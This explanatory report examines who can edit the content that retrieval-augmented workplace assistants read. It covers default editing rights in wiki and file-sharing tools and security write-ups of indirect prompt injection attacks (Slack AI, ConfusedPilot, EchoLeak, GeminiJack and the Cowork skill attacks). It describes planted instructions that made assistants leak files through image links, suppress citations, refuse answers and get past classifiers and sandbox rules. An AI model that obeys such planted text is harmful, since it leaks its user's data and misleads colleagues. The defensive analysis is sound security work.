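# Trust Levels and Write Access for Internal Content in Retrieval-Augmented Assistants

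## Why does it matter who can edit what an assistant reads?

A retrieval-augmented assistant is a language model that receives text from a document collection before it answers a question or takes an action. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020) introduced the basic design, in which a retriever picks out relevant passages and a generator, a language model, uses them as extra context when it writes. This appeals to companies because the model can answer from documents outside its training data, and nobody has to retrain it when a policy changes. Workplace products now use this design with wikis, shared drives, support tickets and mail. In a 2025 survey of 51 chief information officers of US states and territories, 82% reported that employees used some form of generative AI in their daily work, up from 53% a year earlier, according to Help Net Security's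 *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use*.

Many people can edit the documents that a retrieval-augmented assistant reads, usually for good reason, since a wiki that only one person could correct would soon be out of date. But anyone who edits a page the assistant reads also changes what the model receives when a colleague asks a question.

Suppose a company has a wiki page called "Travel expenses" that all 400 employees can edit. The company's assistant can search the wiki and can read and send mail for whichever employee is using it. An employee comes back from a trip and asks the assistant how to claim her costs.

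### From wiki page to answer

Software has to prepare the wiki for search before anyone can ask a question. *ConfusedPilot* (RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues, 2024), a security study of Microsoft 365 Copilot, describes the usual steps. The software cuts each document into chunks and turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It stores the embeddings in a database. When the employee types her question, the system turns it into an embedding too, finds the chunks with the closest embeddings, and combines them with her question into a "modified prompt", which the language model uses to write its answer. The system retrieves the chunk with the mileage rate because it resembles a question about travel costs, and it retrieves any other chunk that resembles one for the same reason.

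Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026) point out in *TriShieldRAG* that a retriever will return any document close enough to the query, true or false. They add that a retrieval library such as FAISS, a common tool for this kind of search, doesn't track who owns a document or who may write to it. Any such tracking has to happen in the system around the library.

Microsoft builds an index for the whole organisation from the text files in SharePoint, its document-sharing service, and ranks results partly by keyword and partly by signals about the user and the people she works with. Those signals help find documents relevant to her, but they don't check whether a colleague's edit was proper. New documents on shared sites wait for a daily indexing run, but an edit to a document already in the index takes effect immediately. In such a system, a change to the travel page can affect the answer the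 next colleague gets before the people responsible for the page have reviewed it.

### One sequence of tokens

The model's input has at least three authors. The deployer (the organisation that sets up the assistant) writes standing rules, such as a rule to answer from company documents. The user types a request. Retrieval then adds passages by whoever wrote the documents. Someone reading an office memo could easily see who wrote each part, but a language model receives all of its input as a single sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words).

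In Harmony, the message format of OpenAI's gpt-oss models, software joins all the messages into one string, which the model then continues. Special tokens mark where each message starts and ends, and a short header names its role. In a worked example from OpenAI's guide to the format, the string contains a system message, a developer message listing some weather functions, a user's question about the weather, the model's reasoning, its call to one of the functions, and the function's result. OpenAI also ranks the roles in case instructions conflict, from system at the top through developer, user and assistant down to tool. A wiki passage that arrives through a search tool would rank lowest. If the application pastes the passage into the user's prompt instead, the passage becomes part of a higher-ranked message, and it is up to the application's builders to label it as separate.

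The markers work by convention. Training teaches the model to respect them, but no gate inside the model reads the header first and then decides whether a sentence may influence the output. The 2020 design shows this in its notation. The generator picks each next token *yᵢ* with a probability

*p*(*yᵢ* | *x*, *z*, *y₁ … yᵢ₋₁*),

where *x* is the question, *z* is a retrieved passage and the remaining terms are the tokens already written. Question and passage stand side by side as things the output depends on. The formula has no separate slot for commands.

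Older software had a related problem, SQL injection, and largely solved it. In an SQL injection attack, someone types database commands into a form field meant for data, such as a surname, and the database runs them. NIST (2025), a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, compares the weakness of language models to this one because in both cases data and instructions share a channel. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, says he thinks the comparison is dangerous because the fix for SQL injection doesn't carry over to language models. A database engine can take the command and the data separately, through a parameterised query, so that it never runs the data as a command. Inside a language model, he writes, "there is only ever 'next token'".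 Developers can lower the risk by training a model to give priority to its real instructions or by marking which passages are data, but he doubts that either method will ever eliminate it.

### Indirect prompt injection

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, and at first the attacker was generally the user, trying to get a chatbot to break its rules. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" for an attack in which someone other than the user changes what an assistant does by placing instructions in content it reads. They argued that retrieval "blurs the line between data and instructions", and that letting a model process untrusted passages is comparable to running a stranger's program. They demonstrated such attacks on Bing's chat service, which used GPT-4, and on their own test applications.

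In an everyday example from David C, a recruiter's system uses a model to score CVs, and one candidate hides a line in his CV telling the model to approve him. He can do this without access to the recruiter's system because the system will later read what he wrote.

Greshake and colleagues sorted the attacks by how the text reaches the model. An attacker can send it actively, for example by emailing someone whose assistant reads the inbox. He can also trick the user into pasting it, or leave it in a source for a search to retrieve. The travel page allows this last, passive route. Its editor saves the text once, and any colleague who later asks a question resembling the passage may receive it. The editor need not know who will ask or when.

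To attack an assistant through the content it reads, someone needs what NIST calls "resource control", the power to modify something the model will take in while it is running. They don't need access to the model or to the victim's chat window. NIST also notes that a third party mounts the attack and that the user is often the one harmed. RoyChowdhury and colleagues observe that in direct prompting, the person who writes the prompt is normally the person who sees the response, so a manipulated answer reaches few other people. An edit to a shared document can change the answers that many other people receive.

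The harm a planted instruction can do depends on what the assistant can do. Natanzi and Tang (2026) note in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* that the same string can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database. With access to the employee's mail, the travel company's assistant can carry out a planted order to forward receipts. If it could only answer questions, it could not forward them, although a wrong answer could still mislead her.

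### The confused deputy

Computer security had a name for this kind of failure, the "confused deputy", long before language models. In 1988, Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* told a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates source code, had special permission to write files in its own directory because it kept usage statistics there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

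No single line of the program was wrong. Hardy argued that the compiler ran "with authority stemming from two sources", its own licence and the permissions of the user who had started it, and had no way to specify which to use for a given file. His remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries the permission to write to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for her output file, and the compiler would write there using only her authority.

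The travel company's assistant is in a similar position. At Tymshare, the person giving the orders misused the program's authority, but here the assistant acts with the employee's authority over her mailbox, and a third party misuses it by editing a page. RoyChowdhury and colleagues apply Hardy's idea to a similar workplace attack. Their attacker is an employee who can store a document on the company drive and share it, and who relies on a colleague's trust in Copilot for the attack to work.

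David C accepts the confused deputy analogy up to a point. An engineer can repair an ordinary confused deputy, as Hardy did, by making each request carry the right authority. But David C calls language models "inherently confusable" because nothing inside the prompt ties a sentence to its author's permissions in a way the model must respect. He advises assuming that some attacks will succeed and limiting what the assistant can do when one does.

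### Permission to read and permission to write

Companies that deploy these assistants usually worry first about leaks, and the products have controls for that. Microsoft states that Copilot's access is "always scoped to the signed-in user's permissions", so an employee who may not open the payroll folder will not get payroll figures in an answer. This control also limits an attack, since a planted instruction cannot make the assistant fetch files that its user could not open.

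The permission filter protects confidentiality, but planted text is a problem of integrity. NIST's *information security* glossary entry, quoting US law, defines integrity as guarding against improper modification or destruction of information, and confidentiality as preserving restrictions on access and disclosure. When the employee asks about her trip, the filter checks whether she may read the travel page. Everyone in the company may read it, so the passage goes into the prompt whether finance wrote it last year or somebody with a grudge wrote it this morning.

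A page that doesn't need limits on who can read it may still need limits on who can edit it. A payroll folder has few readers and, in most companies, even fewer editors. The travel page holds nothing secret, so nobody has a reason to restrict who reads it, and a sentence planted there passes the filter for all 400 employees. A review of the assistant that looked only for overshared documents would find nothing wrong with the page.

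Research on retrieval has often taken integrity for granted. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) describes the typical collection as one with sources known in advance and limited write access. A staff wiki has known sources, but write access to it is not limited. Mohanty and colleagues instead treat anyone who can edit a shared wiki page as a possible attacker, even someone who knows nothing about the retriever or the model. Defences that start from the documents themselves are still scarce. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reviewed 64 papers mainly about attacks and found only four works mainly about the integrity and provenance of the knowledge base or the repair of damage to it. Provenance here is the record of where a text came from, who wrote or changed it, and how it arrived.

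### What to believe and what to obey

The travel page can hold four kinds of text. Two are there for honest reasons, and the other two are planted. A planted instruction is meant to make the assistant do something its user did not ask for. A planted false claim contains no instruction but misleads the assistant's reasoning.

| Kind of text | On the travel page | If the assistant accepts it |
|---|---|---|
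| Fact | The mileage rate | The employee gets the right figure |
| Legitimate procedure | Send receipts over 500 euros to a named finance address | Finance receives the receipts |
| Planted instruction | Forward the user's receipts to an address outside the company | The receipts leave the company |
| Planted false claim | The finance address, altered to one that the attacker controls | The assistant follows the real procedure and mails the receipts to the attacker |

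These are hard to tell apart by wording. The procedure and the planted instruction both tell the reader to send receipts somewhere, so a filter that deleted every such sentence would delete the company's own rules. It would also miss the altered address, which is not an instruction. Yet the altered address and the planted instruction can both send receipts to the wrong recipient. Mohanty and colleagues treat false facts and injected instructions as related but distinct threats. They built their defence only for false facts, and they concede that even there it would not catch an insider who changes one number in a genuine document, because such a small edit barely changes the document's embedding.

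So the page raises two questions: what should the assistant believe, and what should it obey? Factual trust is how far the assistant should believe what a text says, meaning use it as true when writing an answer or filling in an address. Instruction authority is the standing of a text's source to tell the assistant what to do.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) write in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that current models are meant to follow the rule that tool output "should inform but not command". Under that rule, the assistant may quote the mileage rate and explain the receipts procedure, but it may not send anything just because the page tells it to. The planted instruction therefore fails, but the assistant will still pass on the altered address as information, and the employee may well use it. The rule is also harder to apply if she says, "File my claim the way the page says",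 because she then wants the assistant to follow the page. If the edit history showed that only finance staff had ever edited the page, that would be a good reason to believe its mileage rate. It is disputed whether that would also be a reason to let the assistant follow the page's instructions when using her mailbox.

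## Who can write to a company's internal content?

Usually, many more people can edit the travel page than appear in its edit history. Some have access because a colleague chose to grant it, but many have it because of the software's default settings. Other people can get text to the assistant without editing the wiki, for instance by sending an email.

### Default editing rights

Confluence, Atlassian's wiki product, divides a wiki into spaces, often one for each department or project. According to Atlassian's *Grant and remove access to Confluence spaces*, a new page is open by default to "Anyone in this space" with the setting "Can edit", so everyone with editing rights in the space can change it. An administrator can give those rights to the whole company at once by assigning a role to the class "All Confluence users". Atlassian's *What are user classes?* explains that permissions add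 up, so if the whole class has the Collaborator role, which allows editing, an employee individually listed as a Viewer can still edit.

Finance could lock the travel page so that only its own staff can edit it, but in Confluence the lock wouldn't cover the page's subpages. Subpages inherit a parent page's limits on viewing but not its limits on editing, according to Atlassian's *Change who can find content and what they can do with it*. If the mileage rates are on a subpage, all 400 employees can still change them, and the assistant will retrieve the subpage as readily as the locked page.

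In SharePoint, a site's Members group can by default add, change and delete documents, according to Microsoft's *Understanding permission levels*. If a team site is public, meaning open to the whole company, SharePoint automatically adds a group named "Everyone except external users" to the Members group, so every employee can edit the site's files. The added group includes everyone in the company's directory except people whom an administrator has explicitly added as external users, so a contractor with an ordinary company account can also edit the files. On a private team site, people need explicit permission.

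Other SharePoint sites, such as the communication sites that companies use for news and announcements, have far fewer editors. According to Microsoft's *Sharing and permissions in the SharePoint modern experience*, communication sites normally have a few members who write and many visitors who only read. Adding a colleague to a project's team in Microsoft Teams, perhaps just so that she can join the chat, also makes her a member of the SharePoint team site behind it, where she can edit the project's files by default.

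Google Drive separates personal files from team files. A new file in an employee's own drive starts as "Restricted", and she decides when to share it, according to Google's *Set general access sharing options for your organization*. A shared drive belongs to a team. In 2018, Google made "Content manager" the default role for new members of a shared drive, which lets them edit, reorganise and delete content (Google, 2018). Google's *Store & share files or folders with shared drives* indicates that anyone in the organisation can create a shared drive unless an administrator has turned the feature off. The same expenses document would therefore start with one writer if it were created in an employee's own drive, but most of the team could edit it from the start in a shared drive.

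Every workspace in Notion, a tool that combines documents and databases, has at least one "teamspace" that includes everyone. The teamspace's owners choose what members can do there, according to Notion's *Intro to teamspaces*. Pages take on the teamspace's setting unless someone changes it. Notion's *Grant the right level of access with teamspaces and groups* gives the example of a general teamspace where everyone can read the staff benefits page but only the People team has full access to it. If the owners had chosen "Can edit" for the teamspace and nobody had changed the setting on the benefits page, the whole company could rewrite it.

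### How the list of editors grows

Sharing can extend write access beyond the defaults for new documents. When an employee creates a sharing link in SharePoint, the preselected permission has been "Edit", according to Maester's *Ensure the SharePoint default sharing link permission is set*, part of a set of tests for Microsoft 365 security settings. The test follows a Center for Internet Security benchmark that recommends "View" instead. With "Edit" as the default, an employee who only wants colleagues to read a document also lets them change it unless she changes the setting.

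Company-wide sharing links also never expired unless the person sharing the file set a date, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *SharePoint Online Clamps Down on Company-Wide Sharing Links* (2026). Microsoft planned to give administrators an optional expiry policy for these links between March and June 2026.

A larger change followed in the autumn. Microsoft (2026) announced a new kind of sharing link, due to finish rolling out at the end of November. The new link gives access only to people whom someone has added to the file, and it starts with permission to view. This is a much safer default for new documents. However, old links still work, and a person's access is still the most permissive combination of the permissions she has received directly, through groups and through links. A handbook shared with an editable company-wide link in 2021 may still have that link today.

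Administrators don't fully control who can edit internal content either, because some editors can add others. Atlassian's *Set default access for all new spaces created* describes the company-wide defaults as a "recommended starting point" that the people running a space can widen. In SharePoint, a site's owners and members can both add new users by default.

The number of company documents with too many editors is hard to estimate. In 2019, the University of Connecticut warned users of its Confluence wiki that groups with members "from many organizations" could add and edit content in a new space unless its owner changed the settings. The university then planned stricter defaults for new spaces, which would not change existing ones. One wiki's settings from several years ago can't show how common the problem is now. A count of overshared files would also need to separate people who can edit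 a file from people who can only open it.

### Guests and other outsiders

SharePoint allows sharing with people outside the company by default. According to Microsoft's guide to sharing settings, the organisation-wide setting starts at "Anyone", the most permissive of four levels, though individual sites can have stricter settings. At this level, an employee can create a link that anyone who has it can use without signing in. An administrator can limit such links to viewing. If the link allows editing, the company can't list the document's writers, because recipients may forward it and Microsoft's software can't audit who uses it.

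Companies often have good reasons to let outsiders write to their internal content. Google's *How file access works in shared drives* suggests a marketing drive that all employees can open, with one folder of advertising materials shared with an external agency. If the agency can edit the folder, an employee who asks the assistant about the current campaign may get an answer based on the agency's text. She may regard that text as internal because it came from her company's drive.

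Confluence and Notion give guests less access by default. Notion's guests can reach only the pages that someone has shared with them, according to Notion's *Adding members, admins & guests*. Confluence gives guests the Viewer role by default in a space. Viewers can comment as well as read, according to Atlassian's *FAQ* on its role system. A guest who can't edit the travel page can therefore still comment on it, but the comment can reach the model only if the software that indexes the wiki includes comments.

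Atlassian also lets a company open a space to people who haven't logged in. By default they can only view it, and Atlassian recommends keeping it that way, but an administrator can raise them to Collaborator, which would let anyone on the internet edit its pages.

### Text that arrives without an edit

No permission list controls who can send mail to an inbox. *Position* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack in which the attacker can only send the victim an email and can't open her mailbox or any of her documents. That is enough if her assistant reads incoming mail. Calendar invitations work similarly, since the recipient's calendar stores the title and description that the sender writes. A support desk has to accept tickets from customers, so if a company lets its assistant search old tickets, customers can write to the assistant's sources.

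An employee can also send a file request, which asks people outside the company to upload documents to a folder in OneDrive, Microsoft's personal file storage. A supplier's brochure or a candidate's CV then arrives in company storage, and an assistant that searches the folder may retrieve it alongside files that employees wrote.

People can also put text where human readers won't see it. Bhatt and colleagues at Microsoft mention white letters on a white background and invisible Unicode characters, both of which a model can still read. File properties, image descriptions and speaker notes are more ordinary hiding places. Any author can fill them in, few readers open them, and some indexing software extracts them with the rest of the file. Hiding text doesn't give anyone new access, but it makes colleagues less likely to notice the text and remove it, even on a wiki, where many readers would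 usually correct a mistake.

Programs can also write to internal content. Confluence gives apps the Admin role in each new space by default, according to Atlassian's *Manage system operations*. One such app might copy customers' tickets into a wiki page every night, and the edit history would show the app's name instead of the customers' names. An assistant with permission to edit pages may also copy in text from whatever it has just read.

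### Counting effective writers

The permission list of a document leaves out everyone whose text arrives through another source. The effective writers of a document are all those who can change it, directly or through a source that feeds it. If *E*(*d*) is the set of people and programs that can edit document *d* directly, and *S*(*d*) is the set of sources from which software copies text into it, then the set of effective writers is

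*W*(*d*) = *E*(*d*) ∪ ⋃ *W*(*s*), for every *s* in *S*(*d*).

∪ means the sets are merged, with each person counted once. Since *W* also appears on the right-hand side, the rule applies again to every source, and to that source's own sources, until there are no more feeds to follow. If two pages sync in both directions, each page's writers include the other's.

Suppose finance has locked the travel page so that only five people can edit it. The page contains a table of hotel limits that software copies from a spreadsheet, which 30 people in finance can edit, including the same five. The spreadsheet imports a price list that 20 people at an outside travel agency maintain. The page's sharing window lists five names, but 50 people can change the page's content, and 20 of them work for another company.

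Under this definition, anyone who can change something on the page counts as an effective writer, however small the change. If the software imports only a column of prices and rejects anything that isn't a number, the travel agency can falsify a price but can't add text. If the feed copies whole paragraphs, the agency can add text too. The number of effective writers is therefore only a first estimate of a page's exposure, which also depends on what each feed can carry.

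The effective writers of any document that the assistant could retrieve for a question about travel can influence the answer, so even a full count for the travel page leaves some people out. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 152 papers, gives two conditions for a successful poisoning attack. The planted text must resemble the question closely enough to be retrieved, and it must then mislead the model. It doesn't have to be on the official page. An employee who can't edit "Travel expenses" may be able to create a page named "Travel expenses (updated)" in another space, and the assistant may retrieve both. The model would then see two conflicting versions, so this attack is less certain to work than altering the original.

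### The chance that one account is compromised

Most of the 400 people who can edit an open wiki page are honest. An attacker who takes over one of their accounts gets the same editing rights, however, and the page's history will show the employee's name beside his edit. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each account has a 0.5% chance of falling to an attacker in a given year, and that one account's fate has no bearing on another's. The chance that all *n* accounts stay safe is 0.995 multiplied by itself *n* times, so the chance that at least one falls is

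1 − 0.995ⁿ.

| Effective writers | Chance that at least one account falls in a year | Average number of accounts that fall |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | about 2.5% | 0.025 |
| 50 | about 22% | 0.25 |
| 400 | about 87% | 2 |

The locked travel page would be in the first row if it had no feeds, but its feeds from the spreadsheet and the price list move it to the second. If someone added a feed from a wiki page that all 400 employees can edit, the lock would achieve very little, because the travel page would again have at least 400 effective writers.

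In practice, account compromises are linked. A phishing email may reach a whole department on the same morning, and an attacker who takes over an administrator's account may be able to take over many others. When compromises cluster, more years pass without any, so the chance of at least one is lower than 87%. In the extreme case where all 400 accounts were always compromised together, it would be only 0.5%, the same as for a page with five editors. The averages in the last column stay the same whether or not compromises are linked, because they are sums of each account's risk. If each account carries the same risk, on average 80 times as many accounts are compromised among 400 writers as among five.

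That last assumption is doubtful too. Criminals have more reason to target finance staff than to target most other employees, so five finance accounts may be riskier than five picked at random. The figures also give the chance of a compromised account, which is higher than the chance that an intruder plants a sentence, since many intruders want money or mail and will never touch the wiki. However, the calculation leaves out employees who plant something themselves, which would raise the risk.

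### Why limits on reading don't solve this

Under role-based access control, a company gives each employee a role that determines which documents they may open. Before using a document, an assistant that respects these limits checks whether the person asking may read it. This check does not use *W*(*d*), so a page with five effective writers and a page with 400 both pass if the employee may read them.

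Wide reading rights can increase an assistant's exposure. A new employee may be able to open only her own team's files and the company-wide pages, while a chief executive can often open far more. More people can therefore write something that the executive's assistant might retrieve, and that assistant can usually also reach more sensitive material.

In a September 2025 paper, Bhatt and colleagues propose "participant-aware access control", a stricter check on reading. They begin with a case in which the ordinary check fails. Bob emails Alice to suggest a meeting and hides an instruction in the message telling her assistant to look up a project's revenue and propose a date that matches the figure. When Alice asks the assistant to draft a reply, it finds that the revenue is $7 million, which she is allowed to know, and suggests meeting on 7 May. Alice notices nothing odd and sends the draft,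 which reveals the revenue to Bob.

The ordinary check covers only Alice's permission to read the figure. Under the proposed rule, everyone involved in the interaction must have permission to read a document before the system gives it to the model. Bob doesn't have access to the revenue figure, so the system leaves it out. If Alice reviews drafts before they go out, the system may instead ask for her explicit consent to use the figure. If Bob copies in a third person, the system also checks that person's permissions. In a shared document, it checks the permissions of everyone who can read the document.

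The proposed rule depends on who will receive the information, so it doesn't need to recognise malicious sentences. This is an advantage because Bob's hidden request might look just like an honest one from Alice's manager. As long as the permission lists are correct and Alice doesn't consent to a disclosure by mistake, Bob can't use her assistant to learn something he isn't allowed to read. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that companies sometimes set permissions wrongly and would have to find and fix these errors.

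The rule also has a drawback. When Alice writes to someone outside the company, the assistant can use only what that person may read, which could be very little, unless it keeps asking her for consent. So far Microsoft has put a related rule, for training rather than retrieval, into Copilot Tuning, a product that trains models on a company's own documents. An employee may use a trained model only if she may read every document used to train it.

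Participant-aware access control protects confidentiality but does little for integrity. Everyone in the company may read the travel page, so it passes the stricter check as easily as the ordinary one. The rule could still help if the page contained a planted instruction to forward the employee's receipts to an outside address. If the system counted that address as a recipient, it would find that the address's owner has no right to see the receipts, and it would leave them out or ask her first. The rule would help less if someone had replaced the finance department's address on the page with his own. The system might ask her whether to share the receipts with that address, and she would probably agree, because the company's own page lists it as the finance department's.

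## What have attacks on workplace assistants shown?

Since 2024, security researchers have planted text where workplace assistants from Slack, Microsoft, Google, Anthropic and Atlassian would read it, and have used it to extract private data or insert false statements into answers. Some attacks required an account inside the company, while others required only sending an email or publishing a file that an employee would later upload.

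### A message in a public channel

Slack AI answers questions from a company's messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. In August 2024, PromptArmor, a firm that monitors the risks of AI products for companies, reported a flaw in the feature. Its report, *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection*, explains how any member of a workspace could steal a secret from a private channel they couldn't open.

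In the demonstration, a developer keeps an API key (a password that programs use) in a private channel with no other members. The attacker creates a public channel, also with no other members, and posts one message there. Slack lets everyone in the workspace search all public channels, including those they haven't joined, so when the developer asks Slack AI for her key, the search can return the attacker's message along with her own. In that message, the attacker instructs the model to show a fake error with a link to log in again, and to put the key in the link's address. If she clicks the link, her browser sends the key to the attacker's server.

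Slack AI reads the private channel for the developer, with her permissions, and then follows the attacker's message. The attacker never gains access to the channel himself. The developer would have had trouble noticing the attack, because the answer cited only her private channel and the attacker's message didn't appear on the first page of search results. In another test, which showed the user a phishing link without stealing data, Slack AI did cite the attacker's channel. PromptArmor concluded that the citations were largely a matter of chance.

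Slack replied after five days that it found the evidence insufficient, and that members' ability to search public channels was "intended behavior". That answer is fair about read access, but the attack worked because everyone could also write to a place that everyone's assistant searched. Salesforce, which owns Slack, later told Candid.Technology that it had deployed a patch, but didn't say what the patch changed. It also said it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data.

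On the day PromptArmor reported the flaw, Slack AI began to use uploaded files and connected Google Drive documents in its answers. PromptArmor had already finished testing, but thought a planted instruction in a PDF would very likely work too. In that case, an attacker could succeed without a Slack account if an employee downloaded the PDF and shared it with colleagues.

### A false sales report

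ConfusedPilot, the 2024 attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, does harm by causing a wrong answer, so nothing has to leave the company. RoyChowdhury and colleagues illustrate it with an invented clothing company. Alice, a regional manager, writes a report showing that sales of fleece jackets rose. Eve, a saleswoman in Alice's division, saves a second report in which she claims that they fell, and shares it with the sales director, Bob. Bob then asks Copilot how the jackets are selling.

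The false figures alone didn't work, because Copilot described and linked to both reports, so Bob could see that they disagreed and would probably have looked into it. When Eve added a sentence claiming that her report overrode all others, Copilot gave only her figures and never mentioned Alice's report. The sentence had the same effect wherever she put it in the report.

When Eve added another sentence asking for no citation for privacy reasons, Copilot left out the link to her report. When she labelled the report confidential, Copilot refused to answer Bob's question, even though Alice's genuine report was still available. Eve did not need access to Bob's other documents for any of this.

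The researchers also measured how quickly the attacks took effect. They generated between 100 and 500 ordinary documents on the attacked topic from HotpotQA, a public set of questions and source texts, and put them into SharePoint. They then added 1% or 10% as many malicious documents and kept asking Copilot the same question until its answer changed.

| Effect on Copilot | 100 ordinary documents, 1 malicious | 500 ordinary documents, 50 malicious |
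|---|---|---|
| Uses only the false report | 74 seconds | 406 seconds |
| Stops citing its source | 213 seconds | 687 seconds |
| Refuses to answer | 284 seconds | 712 seconds |

Extra malicious documents slowed the attack, which the researchers attributed to Copilot having more material to process. Even the slowest attack took effect within 12 minutes, much sooner than one would expect from Microsoft's daily indexing of new documents.

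After the researchers deleted a malicious document, Copilot kept using it for about 42 seconds. When they removed the false text but kept the file, Copilot kept using the text for about 74 seconds. These periods are short, but once Bob has copied the answer into a memo, Eve can delete her report and Copilot may later retrieve the false figures from his memo.

The experiment measured delay but not how often such attacks fail, so a company can't use it to estimate how likely one is to succeed. In an account for Symmetry Systems, whose chief executive supervised the research, Claude Mandy (2024) says Microsoft contacted the team after they presented the work at DEF CON, a security conference. Mandy mentions no resulting change to Copilot and argues that other retrieval systems have the same weakness.

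### An email from outside

EchoLeak, another attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, did not require the attacker to have an account at the victim's company. Researchers at Aim Security built it in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft, and Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstructed it in detail in *EchoLeak*. The attacker sent an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot, which could search her mailbox and files. When she later asked Copilot about a related subject, it retrieved the email and followed the instructions.

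Microsoft had several safeguards in place. A classifier trained to recognise planted instructions checked incoming text, but it missed the email because the attacker had worded it as an ordinary request to its human recipient. The email also contained a request not to mention it in the answer. Copilot's output filter removed web links from answers, but it missed a less common way of writing them in Markdown, the notation that chat programs turn into formatted text.

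The attacker had Copilot insert an image because chat windows load images automatically, whereas a user would still have had to click a link. The image's address contained the stolen text. The browser would load images only from approved domains, but one of these belonged to a Microsoft Teams preview service that would fetch any address. Microsoft's own server therefore passed the data to the attacker.

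Researchers call such an attack "zero-click" because the victim doesn't have to open the email or click on anything. She does have to ask Copilot a question that brings up the email, but that isn't much protection, since the attacker can write the email about whatever her department works on.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and disclosed the flaw in June. It had no evidence that anyone had exploited it. Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now strips images and the overlooked type of link from incoming external content. They add that Microsoft reportedly introduced options to keep external messages out of Copilot's input in some situations. This would stop some planted text from reaching the model, but Copilot would also ignore a supplier's honest email.

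The paper's subtitle calls EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind. It worked against a real product, but the researchers are the only people known to have used it. A planted message had also caused Slack AI to leak data the year before, although that attack required the user to click a link.

An assistant that both reads and writes email can also spread an attack to other assistants. Help Net Security describes a demonstration, *Morris II*, in which an email containing planted instructions entered an email assistant's database. The assistant then wrote new emails containing sensitive information and the same instructions, so each recipient's assistant could pass the instructions on.

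### Shared documents and calendar invitations

In 2025, Noma Security found a flaw in Google's Gemini Enterprise, an assistant for companies, and in Vertex AI Search, a platform for building search tools. According to SC Media's *Google addresses 'GeminiJack' exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise*, the attack, named GeminiJack, could reach a victim through an email, a calendar invitation or a shared Google document. An outsider could send the email or invitation without any access to the company's files, and a colleague could use any of the three.

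In Noma's example, an attacker shares a document about budgets without triggering a notification. When an employee later asks to see the company's budgets, Gemini retrieves the document, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini Enterprise Vulnerability Exposing Corporate Data*. The document contains instructions for Gemini to search for other material too, such as anything containing the word "salary", and to put the results into the address of an image. The employee gets the budget information she wanted, and her browser sends the other results to the attacker when it loads the image.

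When administrators set up Gemini, they chose which data sources it could search, and every later question could draw on all of them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data*. A document about budgets could therefore lead Gemini to search someone's mail.

Google confirmed to SecurityWeek that Noma had described the flaw accurately and that Google had mitigated it. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Google separated Vertex AI Search from Gemini Enterprise, so the two no longer share language-model workflows. Noma presented the fix on its blog as a remedy for the confusion between instructions and content, but its research lead, Sasi Levi, told SC Media that Google hadn't disclosed the technical details. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Gemini now handles a planted instruction differently or only lacks a way to send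 the results out.

### Files that employees upload

In January 2026, Anthropic released a preview of Claude Cowork, an assistant that works with files on the user's computer. Two days later, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* described how to steal those files. The attacker put a file online and relied on the victim to find it useful, so he didn't have to write to her folder or mailbox himself.

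The file was a "skill", a document that teaches the assistant how to do a particular task. PromptArmor hid the planted instructions in a Word document, in white 1-point type. The victim had given Claude access to a folder of confidential property files and asked it to analyse them using the skill. Claude then uploaded the largest file, a loan estimate, to the attacker's Anthropic account.

Claude ran its code in a virtual machine, an isolated simulated computer that blocked nearly all network traffic but allowed connections to Anthropic's servers, which the product needs to work. The planted text supplied the attacker's API key, so the upload went to a permitted destination but into the attacker's account. The main demonstration used Claude Haiku, a smaller model. In a separate test with the stronger Opus 4.5, a malicious integration guide led Claude to leak customer records in the same way.

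The security researcher Johann Rehberger had described this route in Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* before Cowork existed. According to PromptArmor, Anthropic had acknowledged his report without fixing the problem. Anthropic later described its fix in *How we contain Claude across products*. A proxy, a program that checks outgoing traffic, now lets a request through to Anthropic's servers only if it carries the session token issued to that virtual machine, so it rejects an attacker's key. Claude can still read the poisoned skill and try to follow it, but this upload will fail.

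Microsoft's Copilot Cowork turned out to have a similar weakness in 2026. It automatically loads skills from a folder in the user's OneDrive, so a skill from the internet ends up among their work files. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes an attack that needed only five planted lines in an 81-line skill. The attack succeeded in all five trials and also worked with Claude Opus 4.7, the most advanced model tested.

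Copilot Cowork normally asks for approval before it sends an email or a Teams message, unless the recipient is the user herself. The planted lines made it send her a Teams message containing images whose addresses included download links to her files. Anyone with such a link could download the file without logging in. When she opened the message, the links reached the attacker. If she had set up her weekly review as a scheduled task, the attack would repeat every week.

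PromptArmor treated this as a consequence of the product's design and reported no fix by Microsoft. It suggested that administrators block file downloads from SharePoint. This would make the stolen links useless, but employees could no longer print files, sync them or open them in desktop Office programs.

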